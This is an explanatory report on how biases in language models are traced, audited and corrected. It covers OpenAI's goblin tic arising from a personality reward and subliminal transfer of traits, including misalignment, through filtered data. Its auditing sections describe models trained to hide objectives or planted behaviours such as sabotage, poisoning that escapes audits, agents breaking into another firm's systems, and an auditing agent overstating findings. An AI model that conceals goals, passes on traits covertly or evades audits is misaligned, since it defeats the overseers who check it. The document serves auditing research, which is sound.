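Ranking training examples helps little when a reward caused the bias. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, so the investigator has to compare those answers with their scores and find the instructions behind the scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a developer doing this. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which is a verbal habit rather than a social or political bias.

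### From complaints to a reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common.

OpenAI gives only these relative increases, so the habit could have affected one answer in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Some of the rise could also have come from users asking more often about games or folklore. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as an expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing a model's text with other writing for similar purposes and readers.

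The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The other personalities produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

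Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt with instructions for "playful use of language" and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. The published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures. These counts are observational, so they can't separate the effects of the prompt, the training and the users. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, for example. Sending the same requests with and without the prompt would remove the effect of differences between users.

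OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is better evidence than the traffic counts, because answers to the same task share a topic. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must have been at least 21, since no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 76.2%. With exactly 21 independent datasets, a reward unaffected by goblins would reach that percentage by chance about once in 75 tries. OpenAI had also looked at other reward signals, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

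The comparison is still not an experiment. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. To test this, someone could replace only the word "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the answer again.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often answers written with and without the prompt mentioned goblins during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If both tripled, for example, mentions per thousand answers might rise from 30 to 90 with the prompt and from 0.4 to 1.2 without it.

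OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is plausible, but another reward or dataset that encouraged mentions of creatures under every prompt would produce the same two curves. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how such habits spread. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on one of four behaviours, such as constantly mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 models. For each model, they subtracted the behaviour's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means the habit appeared mainly under the training prompt.

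The habit of mentioning goblins spread widely when the model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but hardly at all under some other prompts. Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Prompts that moved them further produced habits that spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The transfer OpenAI describes is therefore possible but not automatic. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with a goblin in every answer, so their results don't show how far a habit spreads when a reward only favours it.

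OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop in which the reward makes creatures more common in the model's answers, some of those answers enter the SFT data, and the next model learns the habit from them. Suppose goblins start in 1 answer per thousand and the reward triples the rate. If SFT on those answers passes the new rate to the next model, that model starts at 3 per thousand, and the same reward raises it to 9. Removing the reward after the first round would still leave the next model at 3 per thousand.

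A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The loop is still an inference, because OpenAI doesn't show that these examples came from rewarded answers or that they raised the rate of creature mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which fits the loop. But its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may have affected it directly.

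### The fixes and the missing instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after the retirement. If Nerdy accounted for two thirds of the model's goblin mentions, retiring it would cut them by about two thirds even with the weights unchanged, because the same users would now get ordinary answers. The drop therefore shows the effect of the system prompt but little about the effect of training.

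For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction hides the habit in Codex but doesn't remove it from the model.

The bias can be traced to a personality prompt and a reward, but not to the wording that made the reward favour goblins. OpenAI hasn't published the reward's instructions or said whether the scores came from a model reading a rubric or from a reward model. A reward model could also have inherited values from its underlying language model.

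### Why model-written data breaks the trail

If a developer copies a rewarded goblin answer into an SFT dataset without the Nerdy prompt or the score, nobody can tell from the dataset what encouraged the answer. The same is true of the answers from which Kutasov and colleagues removed the extra instructions. If the model trained on that dataset then writes training data for a third model, the instructions that led to the goblins were used two models earlier.

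A word search can find the goblins, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can also pass between models through text that never mentions it. The paper calls the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student.

In the main experiment of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It named owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model with no such prompt, or from models told that they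 loved other animals, had no comparable effect.

More serious traits also transferred. The team fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly, and had it solve school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and anything another model judged suspicious. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers, some endorsing violence, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with below 1% for control students. Neither human readers nor language models could reliably find the traits in the filtered data.

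So in the goblin case, filtering out creature words may not be enough. A model with the habit could pass it on through answers about arithmetic if the next model is similar enough to it. Nobody has reported testing this.

### Why similar models matter

Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights, passed preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 7B did not.

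The team also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, that strengthens a trait. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated text. With a squared-error loss, its first step is

student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate and J describes how the outputs on that text change with each weight. The overlap between the two steps is

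Δ · (student's step) = η × ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Its step also strengthens the trait, whatever the text is about, except in the special case where JΔ is zero. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and this guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it assumes that training created the teacher's trait. In the owl experiment, a system prompt created the trait and the teacher's weights never changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote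 the data, the preference barely transferred.

This also helps predict which traits will transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made Qwen2.5 7B choose that animal, and the students didn't learn those preferences either.

### Later replications and limits

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using low-rank adaptation. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An investigator who tests a student only under a new prompt could therefore miss an inherited preference.

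Feng, Springer and colleagues overturned part of that result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible low-rank update named them 87% of the time. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 distinct sequences, but repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. A dataset that looks harmless in a small trial may therefore pass on a bias when a developer uses more of it or trains differently.

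Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the models really need to share starting weights. They used versions of Pythia 160M that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
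|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is therefore possible without shared weights, but it is usually much weaker. The team also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, so number frequencies alone can transmit much of a preference. In four OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

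Political preferences may transfer especially well. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment and found a larger effect with politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. This doesn't show whether the student's positions on policy changed. The effect was smaller in Gemma and nearly absent in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

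Other papers report the effect for traits besides preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 35 billion weights got better at counting letters after training on answers that a more skilled copy gave to ordinary instructions. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training students on filtered, harmless-looking stories and code from a deliberately biased teacher raised their scores for social stereotypes.

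In nearly all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that naturally arising biases may transfer differently. Some signals that seem hidden are also readable. Feng and colleagues discuss phantom transfer, in which a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, even after filtering, pass on a preference such as a liking for the United Kingdom, including to models from other families. Later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often identify.

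### When the selection carries the bias

A model can also introduce a bias without writing any of the training text. In one method that Feng and colleagues studied, a model with a system prompt to love owls selected pairs from an existing preference dataset, keeping those where the prompt most increased its preference for the winning answer. Student models trained on these pairs with DPO showed a stronger preference for owls, although other people or models had written every answer and chosen every winner.

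Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated random numbers with an ordinary computer program instead of a teacher model. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then left some of the numbers out of the training loss. Their choice of numbers changed the model's favourite. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked varied between models. Because the bias came from the filtering and not from the program that generated the numbers, an investigator who looked only at where the data came from would miss it.

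### Neutral conversations rated in different countries

Human annotators also select answers, so their choices in everyday conversations might pass on unrelated opinions. One small experiment tested this with PRISM. The researchers used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B, each on about 600 pairs rated by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They left out conversations about values and controversial topics, then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

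The models showed no reliable sign of adopting their raters' national opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models matched opinion in their own country about 0.02 better than the average for the other three countries. The Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries worse than the others, and every confidence interval included zero. The American and British models' small advantage is uninformative, because all four models matched American and British opinion best. The calculation would give those two models an advantage of about 0.02 even if the training had taught none of the models anything about opinions.

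Comparing different models on the same country is fairer. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if opinions had transferred.

The results for writing style were mixed. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. These three were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier correctly identified which of the two models wrote a text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

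The experiment was too small to rule out transfer in a large model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs. But the theorem about subliminal learning gives no reason to expect it, because annotators don't share starting weights with a language model. Their opinions would have to reach the model through some pattern in the answers they preferred.

### What to log

To keep the trail intact, a developer has to attach the history of each model-written example to the example itself. For an SFT answer that mentions a goblin, the record could contain:

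| Field | What to record | Use in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | Exact checkpoint, its base model and its training datasets | Finding everything written by a model with a known bias |
| Prompt | User's request, full system prompt, sampling settings and any text removed before training | Checking whether the Nerdy prompt was in use |
| Reward | Version, instructions, score, and the scores of competing answers | Comparing answers with and without the word |
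| Filter | Rule or grading prompt, version, threshold and rejected examples | Testing whether the selection created the bias |
| Later use | Training runs, stage, method and the rest of the data mixture | Identifying which models to test |

The record should include the generating model's own training data and sampling settings as well as its name. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that placed statements about loving bears at either the beginning or the end. Both groups of teachers had about the same preference for bears, but those trained with the statements at the beginning passed on much less of it. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to sample the numbers affected transfer much more than the seed used to train the student.

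Investigators could run further tests if the generating model's weights were kept. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that when a steering vector creates the teacher's trait, gradients from the resulting data correlate with that vector. Investigators might use this correlation to check text that looks harmless.

The record also has to cover the whole data mixture, including the parts that look clean. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some examples had little effect alone but taught a model a hidden behaviour when mixed with contrasting, harmless data. An audit of either part alone would have missed this effect.

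Many examples share most of this information, so a developer can store it once and give each example a short identifier that points to it. Rejected answers take more space, but without them nobody can repeat the comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward. With such a log, OpenAI could list every example written by a model trained with that reward, whether or not the example mentions a creature. Training one small model with those examples and another without them would test the feedback loop directly.

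## Auditing a model whose training records are closed

Regulators, buyers and independent researchers rarely see a model's training records. Most of them judge the model by its answers, and some also have its weights. They can learn a lot about a bias this way, but usually not where it came from.

### What each level of access supports

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access covers the full system, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. For tracing a bias, it helps to divide these further. Each row below assumes the access in the rows above it:

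| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Size of the bias in one version, on the prompts tested | When and how it arose |
| Weights | The same on a fixed copy, with exact probabilities and internal tests | When and how it arose |
| Base model | How much of the bias was there before post-training | Which data caused it |
| Training data | Which examples express the bias and, with retraining, which cause it | Why those examples are in the data |
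| Written instructions | Which rule or prompt produced the examples | Spoken instructions and intentions |

A model's answers are often enough to measure its bias. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently by varying amounts, then trained a neural network to estimate the gap from each classifier's responses. When the estimating network was reasonably large, sending more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to language models, but the reasoning applies to any bias defined by a model's average answers.

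Failing to find a bias is harder to interpret than finding one. If an auditor sends n randomly chosen prompts and never sees the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. After 3,000 clean answers, the rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it could be much higher on other prompts. For example, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), none of the test prompts led Qwen3.6 35B to claim falsely that it had run some code, although a very large search by other researchers had found prompts that did.

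The auditor also has to trust that the answers come from the model everyone else uses. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box access as the minimum, partly because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the developer treats the auditor differently. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the classifier's response to some other input. A detector that saw only the final predictions did no better than guessing, but it improved when it also saw internal layers. A simple precaution is to collect answers through ordinary customer accounts, which the developer can't easily recognize as the auditor's.

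An auditor who has the weights has a copy of the model that the developer can't change during the tests. Internal access can also greatly reduce the number of answers the auditor needs. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognize lies told by four language models. The detectors were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those trained on 3,000 conversations without internal access averaged 0.90, and those trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer averaged 0.92.

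To determine when in training the model acquired the bias, the auditor also needs the base model, as in the tests of national bias. Auditors don't always get access in the order the table lists. For example, outsiders can read OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour specifications without having the weights or data to test whether a passage had any effect.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors do with different kinds of access to a model. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

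To instil the objective, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about research into reward models, which said that reward models favour odd habits, such as adding chocolate to savoury recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws and not to reveal the objective. The model also picked up habits that appeared in the documents but were never rewarded in training, so someone who looked only at the rewards would have found no cause for them.

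Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three teams had the weights and the training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team, which failed, could only query the model through an API.

The result fits the view that access matters, but it is a single failure. If the four teams had been equally well equipped and exactly one had failed, there would have been a one-in-four chance of it being the API team. And because the API team lacked both the weights and the data, the game can't show which would have helped it more.

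Later work with automated auditors gives better evidence about how much access to the training data helps. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. A tool for searching the training data and tools for interpreting the model's internal activations were both key to winning.

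In one transcript published by Anthropic, searching a model's training data changed an agent's explanation of the model's behavior. The agent could talk to the model and search its training data, but had no tools for examining its activations. By step 30, it suspected a commercial bias from reward-model training. At step 126, a search returned over 175 passages about the model's habits and led the agent to an invented study from "Oxford 2024". By step 132, the agent had correctly concluded that the model had trained on fictional research.

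Its final report, 650 steps later, went beyond the evidence. It put 95% confidence on there being a much larger body of coordinated fabrications covering many fields, partly because the habits also appeared in answers about beekeeping and sewing. But a model that has learned to add atomic numbers whenever it mentions an element will do so in an answer about beekeeping, even if no invented documents cover that subject. The report also lists 139 "behaviours", some of which are conclusions about the investigation. A person would have to check such a report before a regulator could act on it.

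### Success rates of automated auditors

A single Anthropic agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The developers had used the game to improve the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many conversations it flagged.

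AuditBench is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

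| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best auditing tools don't need the model's weights, but they need more control over the input than a chat window offers. Each uses varied prompts written by a second model. The tools work partly because a model's continuations can reveal what it was trained on. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only praise, which the auditing agent rarely noticed in ordinary chat. When the target model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to test how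 the model treated such users, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

The agents' success rates depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour. They succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and then with a stronger method of preventing confessions. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

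A 58% success rate means that one of ten guesses was right 58% of the time, so a regulator could receive nine false accusations with each correct guess. The benchmark also gave the agents no training data to search, so it measures how well they identify a behaviour, not their ability to trace it to its source.

A smaller test, a blind audit that Anthropic published in January 2026, did count false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three altered models and flagged neither of the two unaltered ones. At least one altered model was obvious, since it wrote that it was "explicitly designed to sabotage Anthropic's operations".

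### Planted behaviours and ordinary biases

Nobody knows how well these rates predict success on biases that nobody planted. There are reasons to expect both better and worse results.

Ordinary biases may be easier to detect than the odd behaviors of the AuditBench models. Those models were trained not to disclose their behavior, and some showed it only in rare situations. Developers don't usually train models to hide ordinary biases, and a bias toward free childcare, for example, shows up when someone asks about childcare.

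The causes of biases that emerge from ordinary training are probably harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, while a bias from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The training data in the hidden-objective game also contained hundreds of references to the same invented studies, so one successful search led to the rest, whereas the millions of web pages that may tilt a model's politics have no common phrase to search for.

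Detectors that work on one kind of case can also fail on another. With full access, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, they did no better than guessing, and training on more examples sometimes made them worse.

Kane and colleagues offer some of the best evidence on unplanted behaviour. To test whether a model has a suspected behaviour, they fine-tune it on obvious examples while updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it from this limited training, while other models need more. They then divide the behaviour's score after limited training by its score after full training. For Qwen3.6 35B, when they updated 5% of the weights, this ratio was 0.64 for false claims of having run code. It was 0.00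 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found.

That comparison has a weakness, because safety training may make a model resist recommending drugs whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do so. A second test avoids this problem by comparing different models on the same behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, reached nearly its full level of this behaviour after limited training, while comparable Qwen and Olmo models did not.

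The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples that only resembled the planted behaviour. But the auditor needs a rough guess at the behaviour beforehand, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. A clear result shows that the model has the tendency, but doesn't show where it came from.

### What developers must disclose

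Current rules give outsiders some information about training data and very little about instructions:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Instructions covered? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The public | No | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU technical documentation | Authorities, on request | In general terms | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU bias duty for high-risk systems | Authorities | Labelling procedures | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
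| California's AB 2013 | The public | No | In force since January 2026, under challenge |
| US federal procurement guidance | The purchasing agency | In part, if the agency asks | In force until December 2027 |

**The EU's public summary.** Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers that collect text from the web must list the sites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. An auditor could learn from it that a news site was a major source, but not which of the site's pages a filter removed. Under the Act, providers have until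 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

**The EU's technical documentation.** Providers must also keep a fuller description for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires them to describe where the data came from, how they cleaned and filtered it, any methods they used to detect identifiable biases, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This comes closer to the instructions, but a description can leave out their wording. OpenAI could accurately write that it had rewarded a playful personality, and an official reading that would have no reason to expect the model to mention goblins.

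Researchers have no right to see these documents. Companies that build on the model receive a separate set under Annex XII of the EU AI Act, mainly to help them integrate it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides for access by external evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) translates the Code's requirements into levels of access, but for testing dangerous capabilities rather than political or social bias.

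Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take measures against them. The article also covers annotation and labelling, and providers must describe their labelling procedures in the technical file for authorities. Of all these rules, it comes closest to covering annotation guidelines. However, an ordinary chatbot with a political tilt is not a high-risk system. The duty also doesn't apply yet, because an amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

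California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the types of labels in a dataset and the purpose of any cleaning. The law covers systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). A developer can comply without publishing a labelling guideline or a list of banned words.

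In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn California's training data transparency law, AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, citing xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". As the law firm Jones Walker stresses, the ruling leaves open whether the law is constitutional, because the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and a decision is expected in late 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

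The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides and a way to report biased answers. None of these has to include training instructions.

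An agency may ask for more, including the vendor's bias tests, its system prompts and any steps in pretraining or post-training that affect factual accuracy. It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with foreign governments, which would help trace a national bias. A system prompt is a written instruction, but it steers the finished model and doesn't affect the weights unless the developer also trained with it. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable, and it expires after two years unless renewed. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include the requirements in their purchases.

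Under the neutrality principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Intent is very hard to check from outside. An agency can measure a tilt with prompts alone, but it would need the guidelines, the rubrics and probably the people who wrote them to establish that someone intended it.

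### The case for disclosing more, and the replies

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports wider disclosure, arguing that large companies control the information about how their systems work and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. There is a more specific argument for disclosure when tracing a bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that firms and auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another, for example by allowing more queries in place of internal access. This works for measuring a bias but not for finding its cause, as the childcare odds showed.

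Developers reply that disclosure would give away secrets. xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). A high-level summary seems unlikely to do that, since nobody could rebuild a dataset from it. The objection is stronger for the instructions, because an annotation guideline or grading prompt is short and a competitor can use it as soon as it is published. Several other teams reused the published prompt behind FineWeb-Edu.

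Privacy concerns apply mainly to the data. A collection of real conversations may contain names, illnesses and confessions, and removing them all is difficult. A filter rule or rubric usually contains nothing personal, so a developer that withholds its instructions on privacy grounds needs to explain what is private about them.

The third objection is that people would game whatever becomes public. Website owners who know how a quality filter works can write pages to pass it. In the experiment with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia got more of them past the filter, which suggests that this would sometimes work. Developers can also game an audit if they know the test questions. This is a good reason to keep the auditor's questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the developer's instructions from the auditor.

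In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay confidential, but propose that independent auditors examine those details and publish their conclusions. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two are not yet feasible.

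Confidential access helps only if the auditor controls the investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside inquiry held after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in 2026. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. An auditor tracing a bias under such terms might be unable to request the rubric that caused it.

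### Wording a finding

An outside auditor should word each finding to match the access they had. An auditor who has only the model's answers can write that it "agreed more often than" a stated reference. Writing that a bias "arose in post-training" requires access to the base model from which the audited model was trained, and writing that a dataset "caused" the bias requires retraining or a comparable experiment. If the developer opened some records and withheld others, the finding should list both.

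The finding also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, since a developer may change a model or its system prompt within days.

Suppose an auditor has the weights of an assistant and its base model, but no training data or instructions. With invented figures, a finding of the right strength could read:

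> From December 1 to 4, 2026, the auditors asked version 2.1 of the assistant whether childcare should be free for all parents three days a week. They used 2,000 English wordings of the question, gave no system prompt, and required the assistant to either agree or disagree. It agreed in 80% of cases (95% interval: 78% to 82%), compared with 62% of adults in a national survey. The base model, which the developer confirmed as the assistant's starting point, agreed in 50% of cases on the same test (48% to 52%), so post-training increased agreement on this test. The auditors did not have the records needed to identify the dataset, reward or instruction responsible, and have no evidence about whether anyone intended the change. The finding covers only version 2.1 and English prompts, and no longer applies if the developer changes the weights.

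## Correcting a bias and testing the correction

A developer can correct a bias at four points. The corrections that take the least effort act on the finished model. They require almost no knowledge of where the bias came from, but they are the easiest to undo by accident.

| What changes | Cost and speed | What the developer needs to know | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at run time | Almost free, takes minutes | What the bias looks like | It stops working when the context changes |
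| Fine-tuning data | Hours or days of computing | Which examples teach the bias | The base model already has the bias |
| Reward or guideline | Days, plus a judge or new preference data | How to score the bias | The model improves only on what the judge scores |
| Pretraining data | A full retraining, or a shorter run if added late | Which kind of text matters | Later training weakens the change |

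### Instructions at run time

Telling a model to ignore race and gender works well in simple hiring tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) made such tests more realistic by adding a company's name, its location, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompts still included one of four anti-bias instructions, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so a test that looked only for bias against Black candidates or women would have missed them. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions.

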